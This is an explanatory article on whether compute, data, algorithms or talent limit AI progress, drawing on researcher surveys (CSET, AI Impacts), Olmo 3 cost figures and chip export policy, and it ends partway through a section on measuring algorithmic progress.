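# What AI researchers think limits AI progress: compute, data or ideas, and how views differ between communities

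## The inputs to AI progress and four meanings of "bottleneck"

The four main inputs to progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are computing power, data, better methods and skilled people. Researchers disagree about which one is holding the field back, though some of the disagreement arises only because they use the word "bottleneck" while answering different questions. A bottleneck, which economists call the binding constraint, is the input whose shortage currently limits progress, so that adding more of the others helps little.

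The standard list of inputs to AI progress has only three entries. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarized them in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Its example was GPT-3, a text generator from the company OpenAI. Engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, and spent days on high-performance computers fitting a model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, to that text. The triad doesn't list the engineers separately, but most surveys of researchers do, as "talent".

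### What went into one model

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published their data, code and costs.

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and experiment with AI systems. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. By comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, puts the compute for one training run at the frontier companies, which build the most capable general models, at about $500 million.

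Data is the text, images, recordings, demonstrations or feedback that a system learns from. The Olmo team cleaned a pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained on a mix of up to 5.9 trillion, and then on much smaller sets rich in mathematics, code and long documents.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that either give the same performance with less compute or data, or make new abilities possible. The Olmo team reworked its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts problems and learns from scores on its answers, and made it four times as fast. OpenAI probably trained its frontier model GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

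Talent is the supply of skilled researchers and engineers. The Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors. Talent is a separate input from ideas because anyone can read about the faster reinforcement learning and copy it, but a university needs someone on staff who knows how to restart a 1,024-chip run after a crash.

Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have all grown quickly at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives rough yearly rates of 5x for the compute used in the largest training runs, 2.5x for dataset size and 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency. Because all three grew at the same time, it is hard to tell which of them caused AI progress.

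### How the inputs feed one another

Testing an idea takes compute, usually far more than people expect. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that 82.2% of Olmo 3's 8.34 million chip-hours went to development: failed runs, searches for good settings, and experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed. The final training runs took the remaining 1.49 million. Development had taken about half the compute for an earlier set of models with a simpler training process. For Olmo 3, development's share was highest, at 97.5%, in the middle stage of training, where the team was mostly working out which data to mix and in what proportions. A good part of the compute was therefore used to learn about data.

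Companies show the same pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute budget of about $5 billion in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates were 22.6% and 12.3%. The error bars are wide, but all three estimates are well below half.

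Some good ideas need little compute to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each. The transformer, the network design under nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no calculation to test, typically because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have fitted on hardware equal to eight H100s. These figures leave out experiments that failed before publication and later work to confirm that a method still holds at scale, and the Olmo accounts suggest that the omission is large. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold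 a year.

Compute can also produce data. The Olmo developers spent another 4.9 million chip-hours, on slower chips, generating synthetic text to train on. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, put a price on one common technique, in which a language model rewrites real documents as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. They write the total cost, in arithmetic operations, as

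$$C = 6ND + 4N_rRD$$

where N is the number of parameters in the model under training, D the number of training tokens, R the fraction of those tokens that are rewrites, and N_r the number of parameters in the rewriting model. If the two models are the same size, producing a rewritten token costs two thirds as much as training on it. That can be worth paying. When the researchers had only 5 billion tokens of real text for a 3-billion-parameter model, repeating the text made the model worse after three passes, while adding rewrites beat plain repetition at every budget they tried.

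Not all manufactured data helps. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets and the output of simple grid simulations, before training them on real language. With total compute fixed and only 100 million tokens of real text, models that repeated the real text predicted new text better than models given any of the artificial warm-ups. Models forgot the artificial material once the real text began. Spreading it throughout training prevented the forgetting but still brought no significant gain. Rewrites of real documents may help because they preserve the documents' content, which strings of brackets lack. Extra compute can therefore make up for a shortage of data only some of the time.

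### Four questions that share a word

**What limits my own project now?** This question is about one person's circumstances. A doctoral student may be waiting for chips, a roboticist for recordings of a robot arm, and a team leader for a hire. In their experiments, Roberts and colleagues treat small-scale scientific work as "compute-limited", with more real text available than anyone there could use, and frontier training as "data-limited". A student and a frontier engineer who both train language models could therefore name different inputs and both be right. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about such constraints in *Resource Democratization*.

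**What caused past progress?** The contributions of ideas and compute can be hard to separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains in language-model training efficiency between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. These were the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Both changes were ideas, but their gains grow with the amount of compute, so developers with 2017-sized budgets would have got much less out of them. The 88% is extrapolated from smaller experiments, and the exact figure matters less than the dependence on compute.

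**Would more of the same be enough to reach a stated goal?** This question concerns scaling, which means training or running a system with more compute and data while keeping the method broadly the same. It can be answered only for a specific goal. According to forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs will grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. The same report says it is unclear how far the resulting gains will extend to fields where training data is scarce and performance is hard to judge. A researcher can believe, without contradiction, that more compute would improve next year's models and that no amount of it would produce a machine with human-level understanding.

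**What would limit progress next if another input became plentiful?** Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this for compute in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The compute that developers spend on the main stage of training grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows only about 3%, so they fixed the data at 200 million tokens and asked what unlimited compute could do with it. With standard methods, larger models and more repetition eventually made results worse because the models started to memorise the data. Results improved when they used a penalty on large parameters up to 30 times stronger than normal and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match this. In this experiment, plentiful compute made data the limit, and better methods then eased that limit. *What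 if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI systems made research labour plentiful instead, and names compute and data as possible next limits.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a deliberate simplification, that a field's output equals the scarcest of three inputs:

$$\text{output} = \min(\text{compute},\ \text{data},\ \text{ideas})$$

The numbers below are invented.

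| | Compute | Data | Ideas | Output | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten years ago | 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 | Compute |
| Today | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 | Data |
| Today, with data doubled | 100 | 120 | 80 | 80 | Ideas |

In this example, four researchers could name three different bottlenecks and all be right. The first is thinking about how the field got started and says compute. The second is looking at the present and says data. The third has heard that a large new dataset is coming and says ideas. The fourth works at a university whose own compute stands at 10, and also says compute.

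Even in a model this simple, there is no good way to say what percentage of past progress came from compute. Output rose by 55, from 5 to 60. Without the growth in compute, it would still be 5, so progress did need compute. But growth in compute alone would have raised output only to 15, where ideas would have limited it. Without the growth in ideas, today's output would be 15, and without the growth in data it would be 20. The losses from removing the growth in compute, ideas and data are therefore 55, 45 and 40, which add up to 140, more than twice the actual gain.

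The bottleneck also depends on the goal. Reaching a target of 75 requires only more data, but no amount of compute and data can reach 90 while ideas remain at 80.

Real inputs are less rigid than this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Rewriting is a simple example. In today's row, 40 units of compute stand idle. If the field can turn three units of compute into one unit of data, it can convert 30 units of compute into 10 of data. That leaves 70 units of each, and output rises from 60 to 70. Extra compute then raises output again, by a quarter of a unit for each unit added. "Data is the limit" and "we need more chips" are now both fair descriptions of the same field.

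### Communities and policy

A community here is a group of researchers who share a subfield (such as robotics, computer vision or natural language processing), a type of employer or a country, and who mostly hear from one another. Communities have different amounts of each input. The web already has enormous quantities of text for training language models, while someone has to record a robot's movements. Researchers at a frontier company and a university can read the same papers but have very different computing hardware, and export rules limit the chips available to researchers in some countries. Communities also differ in which of the four meanings of "bottleneck" they tend to assume.

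Governments act on beliefs about what limits AI progress. In 2023, CSET described a "predominant narrative" in which compute is the key bottleneck for AI and therefore a convenient lever for policymakers. CSET connected this narrative with controls on chip exports and with the National AI Research Resource, a US plan for shared research infrastructure. It warned that supplying compute at home or restricting it abroad may affect some kinds of AI research much more than others.

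Funding public compute is a bet that individual projects are short of compute. In the example, the funding helps the university that has 10 units until it reaches 60. After that, the money would do more good if spent on data.

The case for export controls depends on what limits a rival's progress, and the United States has recently tightened its controls. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also extends licensing to chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned customers, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In the strict version of the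 example, cutting a rival's compute from 100 to 70 doesn't reduce its output, because data already limits output to 60. If the rival can convert three units of compute into one unit of data, the same cut lowers its output from 70 to 62.5.

Barnett concludes that the controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware for that. The conclusion doesn't cover the training of very large models, which needs far more hardware. It may also stop being true, because on current trends the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap on chips could then start to slow the discovery of algorithms too.

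## What researchers say limits their own projects

The fullest evidence on what limits researchers' own projects comes from a survey that CSET ran in June and July 2022. Its staff published the results in a 2023 policy report, *The Main Resource is the Human*, and in a 2024 conference paper by Gelles and colleagues. Respondents reported more trouble with people and data than with compute. Gelles and Kinoshita said in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), that the team had expected compute to be the biggest problem.

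### Whom CSET asked

The team wanted to reach people who do AI research in the United States, not everyone who uses AI at work. They listed researchers who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences from 2016 to 2021 and found email addresses for 27,172 with a US affiliation. Industry researchers publish less in those places, so the team added a second list from LinkedIn of people with job titles such as machine-learning engineer and technical staff at 46 AI start-ups. They drew roughly 5,000 of these profiles at random and found 3,894 addresses.

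CSET used 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones from these lists. Among those who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government. Most of the industry group (84 people) worked for companies with more than 500 employees. CSET also collected 47 responses through personal networks but left them out of the main analysis. Including them didn't change the core results.

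The questionnaire took about eight minutes and first screened out anyone who didn't "build, develop, study, or maintain" AI systems at least some of the time. Respondents then thought of two projects from the previous five years: the one that had made the "most significant contribution" to progress in their field, and the one that had used the most compute. For 67% of respondents, these were the same project.

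### People and data came first

When respondents rated the factors in the success of their most significant project, 90% called "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

These ratings are weak evidence about bottlenecks, despite the large gap between them. Respondents rated each factor separately, so they didn't have to choose between factors. Nearly all research needs specialised knowledge, but plenty of good research needs only modest compute, and a respondent with such a project could fairly rate "large amounts" as unimportant. An input can also be essential to a project even when researchers already have enough of it.

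The budget question from Gelles and colleagues did make respondents choose one answer. It asked what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or most recent AI project doubled. About half (52%) would hire, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. The 52% combines two answers, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers". At least one of these must have drawn 26% or more, so a hiring answer would still have ranked first if the team had reported them separately.

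A third set of questions, which comes closest to the definition of a bottleneck, covered how often respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project over the past two years because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. They answered on a five-point scale. Lack of data and lack of people had each led them to reject and abandon projects more often than lack of compute had, and differences that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Lack of data was again the most common reason for revising projects, but lack of compute and lack of people led to revisions equally often.

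The figures for compute alone are more mixed than the headline result. Some 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they were short of compute, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. This is probably because teams can cut their use of compute in small steps. A team short of chips can still run a smaller project by training a smaller model or making fewer comparisons, whereas a team with no data or staff cannot run one at all.

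The 2022 surveys don't show how much researchers lose by scaling down their projects. Revising a project might mean dropping a minor check or the experiment that would have settled the question. One respondent complained that papers "are often rejected on the grounds of limited experiments", which a lack of compute had limited.

Respondents also chose which government resources they would find useful. Grants came first with 325 votes, followed by compute with 268, data with 238 and technical staff with 148. Compute's second place seems inconsistent with the other answers, but Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer flexible help, and almost any project can use extra chips while a given dataset suits only a few. Respondents who commented tended to want money they could spend as they saw fit. Respondents also credited compute more than any other factor with the previous decade's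 progress, but that is a separate question from what limited their own work.

### Universities and companies looked alike

A common worry is that companies have pulled far ahead of universities in computing power. The survey gave only partial support for it. For their most compute-intensive project, academics reported spending significantly less on compute than industry researchers did. They reported similar amounts of use, measured in GPU-hours. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training. Four GPUs running for ten hours make 40 GPU-hours.)

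The bills differ much more than the hours, in large part because universities own their hardware. About 82% of academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of industry researchers, and someone who uses a cluster the university has already paid for may report a cost of zero. Cloud companies also give academics discounts. For these reasons, and because more respondents could state their hours than their costs, Gelles and colleagues trust the figures for hours more than those for cost.

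Counting GPU-hours ignores differences in speed between GPUs, a problem the team acknowledges. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists specifications for the chips that academics commonly use. The RTX 3090, a desktop card costing about $1,300, does 70 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. The A100, a data-centre chip costing about $19,000, does 310 trillion. Two researchers who each report 1,000 GPU-hours could therefore differ more than fourfold in the amount of computation they did.

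Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found this pattern in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other researchers adapt to their own tasks, and surveyed 229 first authors. The number of GPUs per paper did not differ clearly between academia and industry, but industry dominated the upper range of total processing speed.

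The answer categories in the 2022 survey could also hide large gaps. One ran from 50,001 to 500,000 GPU-hours and the highest covered everything above that, so a project that used 600,000 hours would have been in the same category as Olmo 3, which used 8.34 million chip-hours. The industry group included people with AI job titles at any US employer, so it can't represent the handful of frontier companies. A safer conclusion is that an ordinary academic and an ordinary industry researcher ran their chips for similar lengths of time in the years before 2022.

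Significantly more academics than industry researchers said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But the two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would hinder their contributions over the next decade. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of CSET's 2023 report, 70% of academics counted better pay as a significant reason to leave for industry, while 35% counted better computing resources.

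### The heaviest users worried most

Respondents whose largest project used more GPU-hours were significantly more concerned about having enough compute in future, and academics who used the most were the most concerned. Heavy users also changed their plans more often for lack of compute, and more often made compute their first priority for new funding.

One possible reason that researchers with more compute worry more about it is that compute matters greatly to some kinds of research and little to others. A researcher who trains large models can always use a bigger machine, while someone who proves theorems about learning may never need all of a small one.

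If a government offers compute to everyone, the people readiest to use it may be those who already have the most. Gelles and colleagues warn that such a scheme could widen the gap it was meant to close. They based this warning on what people said they wanted in 2022, and did not observe what happens when compute is offered. A programme could also reserve machine time for newcomers. The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, for instance, has small, quickly approved allocations for first projects alongside large competitive ones, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

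### Projects that nobody proposes

A more troubling explanation for why light users worry so little about compute is that people choose projects that fit the compute they have. A researcher with four GPUs who picks a topic that needs four will truthfully report that compute isn't holding the project back.

In an interview with AIhub, Gelles and Kinoshita lean towards this reading. They think academics with little compute have already adapted by settling into subfields and projects that need less, though the next set of researchers might still benefit from more. One survey respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

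These answers are hard to interpret because researchers who have already given up compute-heavy work may not report a lack of compute. Suppose that in a field of 100 researchers, 50 would most like to train large models but only ten can get the chips. The other 40 gave up years ago and now analyse models that other people have released. If a surveyor asks all 100 whether a lack of compute has made them reject a project in the past two years, the ten say yes, because their experiments keep growing, and the other 90 say no.

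Suppose that in a second field only ten people ever wanted to train large models, and all ten can. A survey would get the same answers as in the first field. But extra compute would help only those ten, while in the first field it would change what 40 more people work on.

The budget question doesn't avoid this problem, because it asked about the respondent's *current* project. Someone who analyses released models would sensibly spend new money on another analyst. Doubling a small budget also might only turn four GPUs into eight, while training a model like Olmo 3 took 1,024.

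However, self-selection alone can't explain why respondents reported shortages of data and colleagues more often than shortages of compute, since people avoid projects that lack any of these. Compute shortages would also have to be easier to foresee. That is plausible, because a researcher can estimate the chips and days a training run needs before starting, but may discover only halfway through that the data is dirty or that a key student is leaving. This is still a guess, which the survey did not test.

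Asking researchers about work they didn't do gives better evidence. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 members of the natural language processing community. Of these, 57.4% said that in the past year a lack of computational resources had stopped them from running experiments important to one of their projects, while 36.2% said it had not. About a third thought the community would often or always have valued their work more if they had had more compute.

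Even this question covers only experiments within existing projects, so it misses researchers who have left compute-heavy topics altogether. On the other hand, language research is one of the more compute-hungry parts of AI, and a survey about computing costs will attract people who are annoyed about them, so the 57.4% isn't a good estimate for AI as a whole.

Researchers at small companies in that survey were among those with the fewest GPUs, yet they seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments. According to Gilbert + Tobin, start-up employees in the 2022 survey likewise put talent first and credited data more than compute for their successes. The numbers are small in both surveys, but the results are what one would expect if companies with little hardware take on work that needs little.

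Khandelwal and colleagues came closer to asking what researchers would do with more compute. In April 2024 they surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries. Most used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. Only 17% were pre-training models of under a billion parameters, that is, training them from scratch on general data. A majority said they would run more compute-intensive kinds of experiment if they had the hardware, which is consistent with researchers choosing projects to fit the hardware they have. The sample is tiny, though. The researchers recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were doctoral students.

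Researchers' behavior may be more informative than their statements. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic-only teams had come to make up a smaller share of compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models. This is consistent with academics moving to topics that need less compute. But their share would also fall if they stayed and companies added researchers to compute-intensive topics, or if academics joined the companies.

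Only 13.3% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined focused on pre-training, the one stage of model development that used significantly more GPUs than the others. Nearly half studied inference, or running a finished model. So even in the branch of AI that uses the most compute, most published work was of a kind that can be done on a small machine.

A fair number of researchers in 2022 had probably already adapted to a shortage of compute and so didn't report one, though nobody knows how many. Some may prefer the work they ended up with, so the shortage no longer matters to them, even if it once determined their careers.

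### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after CSET finished collecting answers. None of the later surveys repeats CSET's comparison of compute with data and people, so any change since then has to be inferred from researchers' projects, hardware and complaints.

AI researchers' topics have changed a great deal. *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill by Micah Musser, lead author on CSET's report, argued that charts of rapidly growing compute use misrepresented the field. The charts drew on a database of "notable" models, and about three quarters of the 25 newest entries with compute figures were language models. Musser wrote that the share of AI researchers who focused on language modelling was certainly not that high.

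That argument was good in 2023 but is weaker now. Hao and colleagues counted foundation-model papers at eight leading conferences and found that their share of accepted papers rose from 2% in 2022 to 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Five of the eight conferences specialise in language, so the shift across all of AI was probably smaller. Even so, foundation-model research was marginal when CSET's respondents answered and had become a large part of the field two years later.

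The typical researcher's hardware changed much less. In 2021, 62% of the respondents who reported their GPU count to Lee and colleagues could use fewer than eight. In 2024, the typical academic surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the normal range was one to eight. Hao and colleagues found that the median foundation-model paper also used four GPUs, with no clear rise between 2022 and 2024. The median project had four contributors, or about one GPU per person.

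Published figures probably understate how many GPUs projects use. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number the first author reported to them. In 46% of cases the author had used more, often for experiments not reported in the paper, and in 15% the author had used fewer.

Chips have improved, so four GPUs in 2024 could do more than four in 2021. But only 10% of the academics in the 2024 survey had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre model, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines. Renting costs more than buying over the long run. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. They complained of waiting up to two or three days to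 use it, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41%, the institution's cluster couldn't spread one job across several machines, which rules out training larger models.

Part of this shortage is a shortage of know-how. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, on four A100s. It would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best combination of existing efficiency techniques. A lab with an engineer who knows those techniques would get more than twice as much out of the same chips and might well tell a surveyor that compute was no great problem, while a lab without one would blame the chips. Know-how can only help so much, since the 6.9-billion-parameter version would still take 170 days on the same hardware.

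Meanwhile the largest companies moved much further ahead of universities. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) compared purchases of H100 GPUs announced around 2024. Princeton was buying 300 and the University of Texas at Austin 600, which put them among the best-equipped universities in the world. Meta announced 350,000. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. Its figures on a typical academic's hardware still come from the 2024 survey of 50 people.

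More recent evidence comes mostly from shared national machines. In the United Kingdom, a government-commissioned evaluation found that the first two supercomputers of the AI Research Resource, a public programme, had enough capacity for their users during the period studied. The evaluators added that demand was already starting to look constrained by capacity, according to Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. A companion survey of compute users, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, found that national facilities supply just under a third of the compute academics use. The consultants warn that the survey probably over-represents people who already use those facilities. Because it covers current and expected use of large computers, researchers who long ago chose work that doesn't need them also have little reason to respond.

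Access to computing appears tighter in Australia. AI research is adding to the load on already overstretched supercomputers, and academics are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

Companies with far more hardware report shortages too. Bryan Catanzaro leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips AI researchers use. He told Fortune (2026) that a main part of his job is now securing compute for the research teams, whose primary complaint is that they want higher limits. This is one manager's account, but it matches the pattern among heavy users in 2022. A researcher at Nvidia can plan experiments that a doctoral student with four GPUs would never propose, and so runs into the limit more often.

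## What researchers credit for past progress and expect to matter next

CSET's respondents reported more trouble with people and data than with compute, yet they credited compute more than anything else for the previous decade's progress in AI. These answers are compatible, because a researcher who never needed more than four GPUs could still see that large machines had transformed the field. Compute also tended to come first in a second series of surveys, which asked a very different question, though the margin is hard to interpret.

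### What if there had been half as much?

The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It emailed people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues and gave each of them a random selection from a long questionnaire. Five questions concern the causes of progress, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives their full wording. In one, respondents estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities they would expect to have seen over the past decade with half as much researcher effort (500 researchers in place of every 1,000). In three others, they considered half as much work on training datasets, half as much funding, or half as much progress in algorithms. The fifth was about the cost of computing.

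In 2016 each respondent saw three of the five questions, and each question received between 59 and 71 answers. For the second round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses to the whole survey, a response rate of 17%. For the third round, AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six publication venues and paid respondents $50. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

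The table shows the median answers for 2016 and 2022, as percentages of progress lost. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the 2023 answers as a chart in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so the last column gives the order they describe.

| Imagined change over the past decade | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% | Largest loss |
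| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% | Among the smallest |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% | In between |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% | In between |
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% | Among the smallest |

AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 and asked them to imagine it had fallen by a factor of 5 instead, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. A lab with a fixed budget would then finish the decade with a quarter of the hardware it actually had, rather than half. The question about researchers removed half of them, so to match it, the compute question should have asked respondents to imagine a tenfold fall.

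The 2016 wording may also have led people to give higher numbers for compute. Respondents were asked to write 75 if they thought progress was proportional to the amount of hardware a dollar buys, and 50 if they thought it was proportional to the number of researchers. The median answers were 50 for compute and 30 for researchers, which are nearly level as fractions of those examples, at about two thirds and three fifths. The same calculation for 2022 gives four fifths for compute and one half for researchers, so the wording accounts less well for compute's lead in that round.

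Researchers who answered 50% to the question about algorithms and 25% to the question about researchers weren't contradicting themselves, because halving algorithmic progress is different from halving the effort that produces it. Several groups often work on the same idea, so half as many researchers might still have found well over half of the insights.

In 2022 the median estimates of how much progress would have been lost by halving compute, data or algorithms added up to 160%. If each input had contributed separately to progress, halving it would have removed half of its contribution, and the three losses would have totaled only about 50%. One would expect a total as high as 160% from people who think the inputs depend on one another. If output depends strictly on the scarcest input and all three have grown in step, halving the growth of any one of them halves progress. But people who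 answer "half the input, half the progress" without much thought would produce similar numbers.

Some respondents seem to have been confused. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a wide range of views on every input and more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they could easily explain, and they thought some respondents may have misunderstood the question. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so many were judging a decade of progress they had only partly witnessed. Grace and colleagues argue that the fairly even answers are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. This evidence is weak, because confused answers would also make the results for different inputs more similar.

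Algorithms fell from joint first in 2016 to near the bottom in 2023. The 2016 ranking rests on only 59 answers, and the 2023 survey drew on more venues. A shift in opinion would still make sense, since the 2023 respondents had just seen language models grow larger over the past year.

### Compute for the past, algorithms for the future

CSET put its questions to US researchers in the same summer as the second ESPAI round. Gelles and colleagues asked how far respondents agreed that each of five factors had driven AI progress over the past decade, and then how far each would drive it over the next. These are the shares who strongly agreed:

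| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| Stronger backing for AI work | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| A larger number of AI researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Compute fell from a clear first to fourth and algorithms rose from last to first, while the other three factors changed by no more than nine points. Respondents rated each factor separately, so the table doesn't show that anyone chose algorithms over compute. Two fifths still strongly agreed that compute would drive progress over the next decade.

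One explanation is that the respondents held a consistent view that bottlenecks move. On this view, once compute went from scarce to much more plentiful, something else would limit progress. They also had reason to doubt that compute could keep growing as fast. Gelles and colleagues cite earlier research which concluded that the economic and environmental costs of continued growth would become unrealistic. If compute grows more slowly, other inputs will have to supply a larger share of any further progress.

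Hindsight probably also makes ideas easier to overlook. Chips and parameters are easy to count, but a successful idea soon becomes standard practice and no longer seems like an idea. A student who started in 2020, for example, may think of the transformer as simply what a language model is.

The wording could also favour algorithms in the forecast. "Better algorithms" is a broader prediction than "more compute" because it covers almost anything a researcher might invent by 2032, and most people expect some inventions in a decade.

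Self-interest may also shape these views. Academics with small machines would like ideas to matter, and researchers who run large ones can use the importance of compute to argue for bigger budgets. Respondents who used more GPU-hours agreed more strongly that compute had driven progress and would continue to. But they may have chosen compute-heavy work because they already believed compute mattered.

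Self-interest is also a poor explanation for the answers about the past. Researchers who wanted to flatter their own profession would have given ideas and people plenty of credit, but algorithms and researchers came last in CSET's survey, and researcher effort ranked at or near the bottom in every round of ESPAI. Wishful thinking could more easily affect forecasts, which can't yet be checked against a record. CSET didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so its survey can't separate wishful thinking from a reasonable guess about the next bottleneck.

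Researchers were enthusiastic about ideas before the recent growth in compute. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of people at one conference on the philosophy of AI and two on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. About 550 people received the questionnaire and 170 responded. They could select any number of approaches that might contribute most to machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

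Cognitive science was the most common choice, ticked by 47.9% of respondents. Algorithms from computational neuroscience and "integrated cognitive architectures", which combine several mental abilities in one system, each had 42.0%. Artificial neural networks followed with 39.6%, faster computing hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%, and 32.5% chose methods that were still completely unknown.

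The next decade's progress came mostly from using neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets together, which the respondents had ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. More than a third of respondents had picked each of these, but the study of the mind was more popular. The ranking is weak evidence, because Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make people think before they gave dates, and wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance".

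In a 2019 survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts about compute more directly. Most predicted that unlimited compute would increase progress by at least 50%, according to Gelles and colleagues, but the survey had no matching question about data or talent.

### Measuring the contributions

Language models offer a way to check these opinions, because researchers have tested them on the same kinds of text for many years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They used scores for predicting the next word and fitted an equation of this form:

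$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the year of publication, counted from a reference year Y₀. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. Error falls with larger models, more training text and later publication dates. The researchers treat any improvement over time that isn't explained by model size or the amount of training text as algorithmic progress.

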